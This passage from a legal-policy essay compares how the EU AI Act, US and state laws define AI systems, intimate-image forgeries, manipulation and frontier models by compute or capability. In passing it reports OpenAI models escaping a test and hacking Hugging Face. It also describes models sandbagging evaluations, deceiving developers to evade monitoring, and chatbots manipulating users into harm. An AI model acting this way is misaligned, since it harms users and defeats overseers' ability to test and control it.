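7. The outputs "can influence physical or virtual environments". A payment order changes a bank balance.

Only the fifth element, the capability to infer, excludes the payroll program. The Commission calls this capability an indispensable condition, and it is necessary because the other six elements would cover nearly all software.

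In ordinary speech, the payroll program also infers a wage from the hours. The Commission keeps it outside the definition by reading "infers how to" as mainly about how people build a system. A programmer wrote the payroll rules, whereas a machine-learning system derives its rules from data. The shop's face-matching camera easily meets the definition because its developer trained the network on labeled photographs. Bledsoe's landmark method also matched faces, but it would probably not meet the definition because people chose the distances it compared.

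Recital 12 complicates this by naming two families of techniques that enable inference, machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. It also excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined. But people write the rules of an expert system, as the law-firm blog Data Protection Report observed. One way to reconcile the two passages is that an expert system chains its rules together and may reach a conclusion nobody wrote down, whereas a payroll program carries out fixed steps. The Commission comes close to this distinction when it describes expert systems as able to "reason". Yet it lists early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI and later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining the difference.

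### What the 2025 guidelines exclude

The definition began to apply on February 2, 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines a few days later. They do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. On the inclusive side they are conventional. Spam filters, fraud detectors, robot arms that learn by trial and error, and language models are all AI systems. The controversy concerns four kinds of system that the European Commission places outside the definition because they infer only "in a narrow manner":

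- Systems for improving mathematical optimization. One example is a weather model that uses machine learning to approximate cloud physics faster, and another is software that allocates a satellite's bandwidth.
- Basic data processing, such as database searches, ordinary spreadsheets and sales dashboards.
- Classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb that programmers write in advance. The example is a chess program that searches possible moves and scores positions without learning from past games.
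- Simple prediction systems, "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". Forecasting tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is one.

The first exclusion depends mostly on what the software is for, the second and third on technique, and the fourth on how well the software performs. The Commission also treats a method's age as a clue, because one that people have used "in consolidated manner for many years" may be basic data processing.

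The Irish Council for Civil Liberties' statement *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) calls this reasoning bizarre and rightly treats the age of a method as irrelevant. Old methods can do harm. The formula behind Britain's school grades in 2020 used decades-old statistics, which would count in favor of excluding it. An age test also narrows the law over time, because machine learning that is new today will have a long record in fifteen years and could then drop out of the Act without a vote.

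### Whether the technique test has come back

Article 3(1) names no technique, and the Commission says that the definition's autonomy element does not depend on one. But the Commission titles its discussion of the fifth element "Inferencing how to generate outputs using AI techniques", and the phrase "using AI techniques" is not in the article. A company therefore has to identify the method its engineers used before it can decide whether a system infers. If the Commission excludes that method, the system falls outside the Act whatever its effects.

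Lawyers writing on Technology's Legal Edge, a DLA Piper blog, make this objection. A single neuron in a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, much as a linear regression does, so they see no technical point at which ordinary computing becomes AI. They call the result a "cliff edge", where very similar systems can face either heavy duties or none. They say that the guidelines exclude rule-based expert systems, but the Commission lists these as AI. The test is also not purely technical, since the exclusion for simple prediction applies even to systems that, in the Commission's words, may technically rely on machine learning.

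The same lawyers would grade systems by autonomy and adaptability, an idea they take from a 2022 British proposal. That seems unlikely to work for the harms in the Act's list of high-risk uses. A credit model that never changes after installation, and whose scores a clerk confirms, has little autonomy or adaptability. Their scheme would therefore impose light duties or none, however many people the model caused the lender to refuse.

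### The dispute over regression

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event, such as a borrower failing to repay. It multiplies each fact about the applicant by a weight, adds the results, and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the facts, such as income and missed payments, and w₁, w₂ and so on are their weights. The constant b sets the starting level. A computer, rather than a person, finds the weights that best fit past loans with known outcomes. Banks and insurers widely use this method to score customers and price risk.

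The guidelines exclude systems used to speed up or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". This can be read broadly, as placing regression itself outside the Act. Bertuzzi (2025) read it this way in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system*, a report for the news service MLex, and added that the financial sector, notably banks, had asked for the exclusion. According to Data Protection Report, regression could fall outside the Act, which could free many credit and insurance systems from high-risk duties.

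The ICCL defends the narrow reading, under which the exclusion covers only tools that improve optimization. It relies on a later paragraph, where the Commission contrasts adjustments that make a system compute better with adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression used to decide who gets a benefit or a loan adjusts a decision model, so it stays within the definition. The group also points to recital 12, under which inference goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". Any one of the three is enough, and a regression qualifies because it learns its weights.

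The narrow reading is better because it fits the exclusion's heading and the recital's wording, and it agrees with the Council's 2022 text, which treated logistic regression as machine learning. The final recital does not name logistic regression, so a bank could argue that lawmakers dropped it on purpose, though they also dropped nearly all the other examples. In its next sentence, the Commission writes that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. This is the bank's best argument, because regressions are models and the phrase is hard to read as referring to anything else. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines on July 29, 2025, with the disputed passages still in them.

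### Two lenders and 10,000 applicants

In an invented example, two lenders receive applications from the same 10,000 people, and each has built a scoring system from the same past loans. Lender A uses logistic regression, and Lender B uses boosted trees, a method that builds hundreds of small decision trees in turn, each fitted to correct the errors of those before it, and adds up their outputs.

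Each lender refuses 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants. Both refuse the same 1,900 people, and each refuses 100 whom the other accepts, so 9,800 applicants get the same answer from both. Suppose 2,000 of the applicants live in one poor district. Lender A refuses 600 of them, or 30 percent, and 17.5 percent of everyone else. Lender B refuses 610 of them, or 30.5 percent, and about 17.4 percent of everyone else.

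Whatever is wrong with one of these systems is almost certainly wrong with the other. The Act treats the assessment of people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, which brings duties to manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and allow human oversight. Those duties apply only if the system is an AI system in the first place. (The Article 6(3) filter, a separate exemption for listed systems, is left aside here.)

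| Reading of the definition | Lender A (regression) | Lender B (boosted trees) |
|---|---|---|
| The optimization exclusion covers only tools that speed up optimization | Covered | Covered |
| The exclusion covers regression itself | Not covered | Covered |
| The performance test applies literally, and regression counts as a "basic statistical learning rule" | Not covered | Not covered |

The last row follows from the Commission's wording, which excludes every system whose performance a basic rule can achieve, whatever method the system uses. Lender B's trees perform about as well as lender A's regression, so if regression is basic, the trees are excluded too. The Commission surely did not intend this result. Its examples of simple prediction are all averages and trivial forecasts, which suggests that it was not considering anything like a credit model.

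As the middle row shows, lender B has a reason to replace its trees with a regression. The switch would change its answer to 200 people out of 10,000 and free it from the high-risk duties. Bryson's remark about second-best systems fits this case, whichever way she meant it. A regression is easier to audit and to explain to a refused applicant. But applicants would lose the Act's protection as soon as the lender switched, while 30 percent of those in the poor district would still be turned down. Where the trees perform much better, as they may with richer data, the switch would also harm people whom the regression refuses by mistake.

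A third lender might have staff write a points table by hand, adding points for a steady job and subtracting them for a missed payment. That system would probably fall outside the definition on every reading, because people alone defined its rules, even if it refused the same 2,000 applicants. The narrow reading of the guidelines therefore solves the problem of regression but not the underlying problem, which is that two lenders can do the same thing to the same people under different law as long as the definition depends on where a system's rules came from.

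### The case for a limit

Those who defend some exclusion have a fair point, because without one the definition would again cover Glauner's program for computing a mean and the spreadsheets that stalled the New York task force. Other legislatures have written definitions this broad. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Weitzel reviewed one hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. He found that a quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would count a dollar-store calculator as AI, and another third had no definition.

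A wide definition of an AI system does less harm when the law sets further conditions before imposing a duty, as the AI Act mostly does. The Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements, because the main duties apply to prohibited practices, listed high-risk uses and a few transparency cases. A calculator that counted as an AI system would still not be high-risk. The exception is the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which applies to everyone who provides AI systems or uses them professionally. A very wide definition would extend that duty to almost every office.

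In *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, Linklaters calls the guidelines opaque and finds it odd that they exclude optimization, when many AI tools do little else. But the firm suspects that this matters little in practice, because the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI, and the question is largely academic elsewhere. That may be true of face recognition, but it is not true of credit scoring, which is heavily regulated and usually done with an old technique, or of the eligibility software that public agencies run on fixed rules.

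The limit is therefore most useful for the mass of office software with no listed use, where it matters least, and most harmful for systems that do have a listed use. A drafter could avoid this with two scopes. General duties such as AI literacy would apply to systems that learn or reason, and the duties for listed uses would apply to any automated system put to those uses. Glauner, who wanted far less regulation than the Act contains, suggested something close to the second scope. He thought new prohibitions should address the use without mentioning AI, since a firm might later achieve the same result by other means.

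Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether a tool has a prohibited or high-risk use, and only then whether it is an AI system under the Act. Bryson (2025) calls the Act as a whole "rock-solid" in *From Definition to Regulation*.

### Whether the 2026 amendments changed the definition

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3, point 1. It rewrote that article's definition of a "safety component" and added definitions of small and medium-sized companies and of slightly larger ones. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the original wording of point 1. Guidelines cannot change the definition, because they do not bind the courts.

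The amendments do make the question less urgent for the two lenders. They postpone the duties for listed high-risk uses, including credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. They also weaken the literacy duty, so companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

Even then, the Act's transitional rule exempts high-risk systems already in service until their design changes significantly. A lender that installs its model in time can put off the question, possibly for years, until it next rebuilds the model. Credit models need regular refitting as the economy changes, so the lender's first dispute with a regulator may be over whether new weights in the same formula count as a significant design change.

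## Definitions keyed to what a system produces or causes

The EU's general definition of an AI system depends on where the system's rules came from. Some of the AI Act's bans and a recent American statute depend instead on results, which can be outputs or consequences. An investigator can look at an output, such as a fake nude picture, but has to infer a consequence, such as a decision that somebody would not otherwise have made. Legislators have found outputs much easier to define.

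### The American definition of a digital forgery

In 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people online without their consent, including fakes. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) calls the fakes "digital forgeries". An image is a digital forgery if it meets four conditions:

1. It is an intimate visual depiction, a term Congress took from a 2022 statute and which includes sexually explicit conduct.
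2. It shows an identifiable person, someone whose face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, appears with it.
3. Somebody created it with "software, machine learning, artificial intelligence, or any other computer-generated or technological means". Altering a real photograph counts.
4. A reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

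The third condition excludes almost nothing. Congress listed techniques only as examples before a catch-all, whereas its 1991 autodialer clause applies only to equipment that uses one particular technique. A prosecutor need not determine whether the forger used an AI image generator or a photo editor. A defendant could argue that "technological means" covers only means similar to the computing terms listed before it, which might exclude a montage made with scissors and glue, but few forgeries are made that way.

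The definition covers an image, and the crime is knowingly publishing it. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must also prove that the person did not consent to publication, that the person had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. They must then prove that the publisher intended psychological, financial or reputational harm, or that the publication caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Congress made harm part of the offense rather than the definition, so a court can usually decide whether an image is a forgery by looking at it.

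The Take It Down Act requires websites and apps that host users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that this requirement may cover more content than the Act's criminal provisions do. The person depicted must identify the image and state a good-faith belief that it is not consensual, but does not have to show harm.

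A weakness of the reasonable-person test is that a forger could stamp "made with AI" across a picture and argue that nobody viewing it as a whole would take it for a photograph, even though the woman in it would still be humiliated. The statute also does little about the company that sells the software, which commits none of these offenses unless it publishes or threatens to publish the images itself.

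### The EU's ban on systems that make such images

The EU banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Portuguese government notice *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições* reports that the European Commission's annual review of the AI Act had identified a potential gap because the banned practices in Article 5 did not include these systems. An effect-based definition covers only the effects its drafters wrote down. Article 5 already had an effect-based ban on manipulation, but that ban applies only when the harm comes through someone's distorted behavior, and a fake nude picture harms the person in it even if it deceives nobody.

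The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also postponed the high-risk duties, bans AI systems that generate or manipulate "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since December 2, 2026. The amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025 included no new ban. The Council and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary.

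The EU's "realistic" covers more than the American "indistinguishable". An explanatory recital applies the word to the person's face, voice or body, even if the setting is implausible. A convincing nude image of a politician on the moon would therefore meet the EU test but not the American one, because a reasonable viewer would know it was fake. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies fall outside both definitions.

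For a company that puts a system on the market, the ban applies in either of two situations:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

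A professional user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make the material, so an accidental nude from an ordinary prompt does not count. The Act's duties for users do not cover purely personal activity, but the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* state that criminal activity is never purely personal. The ban may therefore apply to a teenager who fakes nude pictures of a classmate, depending on whether doing so is a crime.

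The second situation matters because a company can choose how it describes its product. Suppose an app removes clothes from photographs, and its terms tell customers to upload only pictures of people who have consented. Its stated purpose is lawful, so a definition based only on stated purpose would not cover the app. But non-consensual pictures are still a foreseeable result that any customer can reproduce, and the terms do not reliably prevent them. The recital adds that an app intended for intimate images should have a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

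### What a regulator must prove about manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans systems that use certain techniques of influence "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. An authority has to establish all of the following:

1. A company placed the system on the market, put it into service or used it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
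3. Those techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" remove the need to prove intent. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that its provider built to encourage healthy habits. The ban applies if the chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water, and it is reasonable to expect that some will obey and suffer something like a heart attack, even though the provider intended none of this. The Commission also includes systems that learned manipulation from training data without anyone intending it. This is hard to reconcile with the word "purposefully",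 and a provider would surely raise the conflict in court. The Commission answers that the technique must objectively aim at influence, whoever or whatever developed it.

Proving the effect requires two causal links, from the technique to the decision and from the decision to the harm. The Commission asks for a "plausible/reasonably likely" connection for each link. The effect need not have happened yet, as long as scientific knowledge, the circumstances of the case and information about how people use the system indicate that it is likely. The Commission borrows this approach from EU consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. When a system tailors its messages to each user, there is hardly an average case to examine, so the authority may look at particular individuals instead.

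The Commission counts physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. To decide whether harm is significant, an authority considers how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it lasts or can be reversed. Bruises and temporary discomfort are normally not significant. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes that the provider could not foresee or control, such as a user's depression caused by events in his own life.

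I expect most cases to be fought over this last point, because people who come to harm after months of talking to a chatbot often had other troubles as well. The provider will blame those troubles, and the authority will have only the conversations and an argument about what the user would otherwise have done. Even the lower standard of likelihood requires evidence about how users behave, and the provider holds most of it. Under the British drug law, receptor tests substitute for proof of the effect, but there is no equally accepted test for manipulation.

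### Enforcement so far

The EU's image bans took effect only in December 2026. The Commission first acted that day under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. It sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, asking whether nudifying apps were available and spreading on their services and what they had done about it, as Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports. The Commission also opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the new bans, which runs until January 8, 2027. Its 2025 guidelines do not cover these bans, as Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out, so companies have no final official interpretation of "reasonable and adequate".

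Some of the trade in these images falls outside the bans. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. The sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. They also featured 22 members on "gateway" pages, which show a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to a nudifying tool. These pages generate nothing, so they are hard to classify as AI systems that generate intimate images. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover them, which a drafter could do by also prohibiting anyone from advertising or linking to a banned system.

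In the United States, federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the 48-hour removal duty since May 2026. The Act gives victims no express right to sue, according to *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the National Association of Attorneys General. A 2022 law lets victims sue over real images, but whether it also covers forgeries is unsettled. Congress created separate offenses for real and forged images, which suggests that the 2022 law's term, "intimate visual depiction", excludes forgeries. But Congress also defined a forgery as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", which suggests the opposite.

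National authorities are mainly responsible for manipulation cases under Article 5(1)(a), and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. When one company builds both a general-purpose model and the chatbot that runs on it, the Commission's AI Office generally handles the case alone. The 2026 amendments let that office demand information and inspect premises, which should help it get evidence that only the provider holds. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so large, the European Commission concludes that authorities should interpret all the Article 5 bans narrowly, so the words "or the effect" may broaden the clause less in practice than the text suggests.

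### What a provider can know before release

A company can tell from its own design documents whether a technique-based definition covers its product, but under an effect-based definition its legal position may depend on what other people later do with the product.

The problem is manageable for images because the company can test the output. Suppose it makes 10,000 attempts to get nude pictures of real people out of its image generator, and 12 succeed. It then knows that the outcome is reproducible and that its filters stop 99.88 percent of attempts. If users made a million such attempts a month, the same rate would yield 1,200 pictures. The EU regulation sets no acceptable rate, so the company does not know whether its filters are good enough. According to the regulation's recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently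 reduce its likelihood. The state of the art advances and users find new ways around filters, so a system that was lawful at launch could become unlawful without any change to it.

No comparable test exists for manipulation. Before launch, a company can check whether its chatbot flatters or lies, but it cannot check how a lonely user will behave after six months with it. The Commission warns that psychological harm may build up over time without being apparent.

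The image ban also covers tools that people mostly use for other things. The law firm Paul, Weiss stresses in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that the ban extends to general-purpose generators without reasonable safeguards. While lawmakers were still negotiating, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) that a ban could go too far for open-source AI, and argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be held responsible for misuse by others. Shultz and colleagues have the opposite worry, that misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, will not be covered.

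The final text leans toward AlgorithmWatch on what a provider must do after someone gets around its safeguards, since the recital takes open-source release into account when judging which corrections are reasonable. It does not exempt open-source systems, and much depends on the phrase "significant technical modification". The provider of a downloadable generator probably cannot count on a separate filter that the user can switch off by deleting a line of code. If the provider kept nude images out of the training data, a user would have to retrain the model to generate them, which looks significant. A small add-on file that somebody else has trained and posted online is harder to classify. Making the file takes a lot of work and installing it takes almost none, and the regulation does not specify whose effort counts.

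### Whether the drafting answers bring technique back

Limits based on foreseeability and safeguards keep careful providers from being liable for every bad result. For Article 5(1)(a), these limits appear mostly in the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts, while the 2026 bans include them in the article itself. The newer arrangement is better because providers can rely on it in court.

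Regulators still have to consider technique when they assess safeguards. The recital lists data cleaning, refusal training (teaching a model to decline certain requests), prompt controls, filters and abuse detection. These measures help a provider avoid liability, but they don't determine whether the law covers its system. A provider that switches to another kind of model must still prevent the same pictures. Authorities could come to treat "state of the art" as a checklist and pass a provider that has every usual filter even though its system still produces the pictures. The words "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" guard against that if authorities ask for test results as well as a list of measures. A drafter could require the provider to record its test method and results before release, and to repeat the test when somebody reports a new way around the filters.

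The Act's definition of "AI system" is a more serious way in which its bans still depend on technique. Every ban in Article 5 applies only to AI systems, and the definition excludes software that runs on rules written solely by people. A program that pasted faces onto stock photographs of bodies by fixed rules would probably escape the EU ban, although its pictures could be digital forgeries under US law. This gap is small for fakes, since convincing ones now come almost entirely from machine learning, but it is wider for manipulation. A sales program that puts every customer through the same hand-written script of false deadlines may distort as many decisions as a chatbot, but only consumer law would apply to it. A legislature that cares about the effect should write "any software" in the ban, even if the rest of its statute is about AI.

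A reasonable-person test does not refer to technique, and it works well for pictures because a judge can look at the same picture the public saw. The average-person standard for manipulation is similar but looser. It depends on how someone would have decided under conditions that never existed, which a judge cannot observe.

For the shop with the face-matching camera, a drafter could replace the effect-based rule on systems "whose output leads staff to refuse, remove or question a person" with an output-based rule on "any software that indicates to staff that a particular visitor should be refused, removed or questioned, whether or not staff act on it". An inspector could then tell whether the rule applied by reading the alerts on the guard's phone, and the supplier would know before selling the system. The rule would still not cover customers who set off no alert, and protecting them requires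 a definition keyed to the data.

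## Defining powerful models by training compute or by capability

The shop's camera has one job, so lawmakers can describe what it produces. General-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, are harder to describe. The same model may draft a lease and help someone break into a hospital's network, and no legislature can list every output that should worry it. Laws on the most capable models therefore aim at capability, but most estimate it from the amount of computation used to train the model.

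Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model predicts text well. Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications, or operations, that this takes. A developer can calculate the total before training starts. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second together perform 10¹⁹ a second, so they reach 10²⁵ operations in under 12 days and 10²⁶ in about 116. A company renting that many chips has to book them well ahead, so it knows which legal thresholds it will cross and roughly when. The total is also hard to dispute if officials can see the company's records.

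A compute threshold describes how a developer made a model, so it is a technique-based definition used as a proxy for a capability-based one. It works only as long as compute and capability rise together. For years they did, and a recital of the AI Act calls compute one of the relevant approximations of capability. The relationship may have weakened since. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the research group's index of model ability grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The change came in April 2024, at about the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so a total that included it could in principle have kept pace with capability.

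### The lines that legislators drew

On paper, the EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models by capability. Under Article 51, as adopted in 2024, a model carries "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of their model meeting the capability condition or of learning that it will. They may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but it stays covered if the Commission rejects the argument. Providers of covered models must test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Parliament's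 updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

Below 10²⁵ operations the Commission can still designate a model, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, which the Commission may estimate from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
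- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The law doesn't let developers rebut this classification or regulators designate other models. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with the intention of using that much compute. It must then publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety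 incidents. A developer whose corporate group had revenues above $500 million in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, originally had a wider definition than California's. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train, as well as models derived from them by distillation, in which a smaller model is trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 removed the cost test and the distillation clause. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, calls the resulting definition nearly a copy of California's. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*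 (2026).

SB 53 does not cover every serious incident involving a model above its compute line. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, but the state said the event did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That threshold depends mostly on harm. A theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to death or injury. Legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. OpenAI had opposed the law, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

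### Anthropic's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage stating, "In many cases they used considerably less". The same post says that an Anthropic researcher confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53's count also includes reinforcement learning.

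In California, most of the 2026 Claude models are not frontier models, and from January the same will be true in New York. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, because one training run above the compute threshold is enough. Another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, points out that the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models having used more. But the main duties apply to frontier models, so Anthropic need not publish a report when it releases a model below the threshold or notify the state if that model causes a disaster. SB 53 only encourages developers to report such incidents. Its ban on misleading statements also covers only catastrophic risk from frontier models, so California could not use this law to punish a company that voluntarily published a misleading safety report on a smaller model.

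The legislature partly anticipated this. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may need further legislation. But the legislature did not expect frontier models to fall below the compute threshold.

The EU's threshold works better because, at 10²⁵ operations, it is a tenth of California's. A Claude model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be covered in Europe and not in California. But "considerably less" than 10²⁶ could mean less than 10²⁵ for some models, and the EU would then have to rely on designation to cover them.

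In October 2026, a bill written by Anthropic that set a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He also said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. That may be right for some of them, but by Kaplan's figures most of the 2026 Claude models used less than ten times the threshold, so a threshold of 10²⁶ would not cover them.

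Sacks's argument about the future is stronger. As chips get cheaper, more small companies can afford any fixed number of operations, while better methods let the leading companies build more capable models with fewer. A fixed compute threshold therefore comes to cover too many weaker models while missing some powerful ones.

### A smaller model that performs better

Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, company B trains one with 2 × 10²⁶, and both companies have revenues above $500 million. Company A's model used 40 percent as much compute, but it beats company B's on every test, including tests of how much a model helps a novice trying to make a biological weapon.

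| Rule | Model A (8 × 10²⁵) | Model B (2 × 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption above 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered |
| California, SB 53, above 10²⁶ | Not covered | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act from January 2027, above 10²⁶ | Not covered | Covered |
| New York, RAISE Act as first signed | Covered only if distilled from a frontier model | Covered if its compute cost more than $100 million |
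| Draft federal bill, above 10²⁵ | Covered | Covered |

California and New York require company B to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk, but not company A, whose model is more dangerous. If company A later uses another 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations for reinforcement learning, model A's total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁶ and both laws cover it. A company that wants to avoid both laws can stop training at 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations.

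People can also disagree about which operations to count. Suppose company A used a further 3 × 10²⁵ operations getting another model to write practice problems for model A. The AI Act's recital counts the generation of synthetic data, so the EU total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. California's SB 53 lists the training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other modifications, and company A would say that writing practice problems is none of these. If model A learned by imitating model B, SB 53 does not clearly count the compute that went into model B either. New York's distillation clause would have closed that gap.

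In the EU, company B has the better chance of rebutting the presumption, because it can show that a smaller model outperforms its own. The Commission could reasonably reply that this does not show company B's model is safe.

The EU threshold would later fail in the same way. If each new generation matched the previous one with 40 percent of the compute, the third model after model A would need about 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half the threshold, and would help the novice just as much.

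### Testing what the model can do

The obvious alternative to a training-compute threshold is to make a capability test the legal trigger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulated sequence of steps toward a biological attack, some with the model and some without it, and evaluators measure how much the model raises their success rate. If 5 of 50 novices succeed without the model and 20 of 50 succeed with it, the model has quadrupled the success rate. A statute could cover any model that at least doubles the rate, regardless of how many operations were used to train it.

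A test only sets a lower bound on what a model can do, because the result depends on elicitation, the work evaluators put into prompts, tools and the surrounding software to get the best out of a model. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of predicting how well AI agents will do on benchmarks. Apollo Research's summary gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation because the same generation of models can score quite differently. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a 2024 forum post on an earlier Anthropic model, argues that outside evaluators with shallow access may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that users, with far more time, later find.

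A legal trigger makes this worse, because a developer whose duties begin at a high score has a reason to test less thoroughly. A model may also underperform on tests deliberately. SB 53 treats a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring as a critical safety incident in some circumstances, so legislators have at least considered that a model might show this kind of behavior. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

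Under a capability-based definition, a developer learns that its model is covered only after paying to train it, and the model's legal status may change months after release if users find a better way to prompt it.

Loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text, is a measure between compute and capability tests. Developers can read it at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training, before they teach the model to be useful. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that companies set common limits based partly on loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Both men had voluntary limits in mind, but a legislature could borrow the idea. A loss limit would have covered model A if its compute was low because of better pretraining. It would miss a model that got its dangerous skills from reinforcement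 learning, which loss does not reflect, and Kaplan himself lists drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

### Letting a regulator decide

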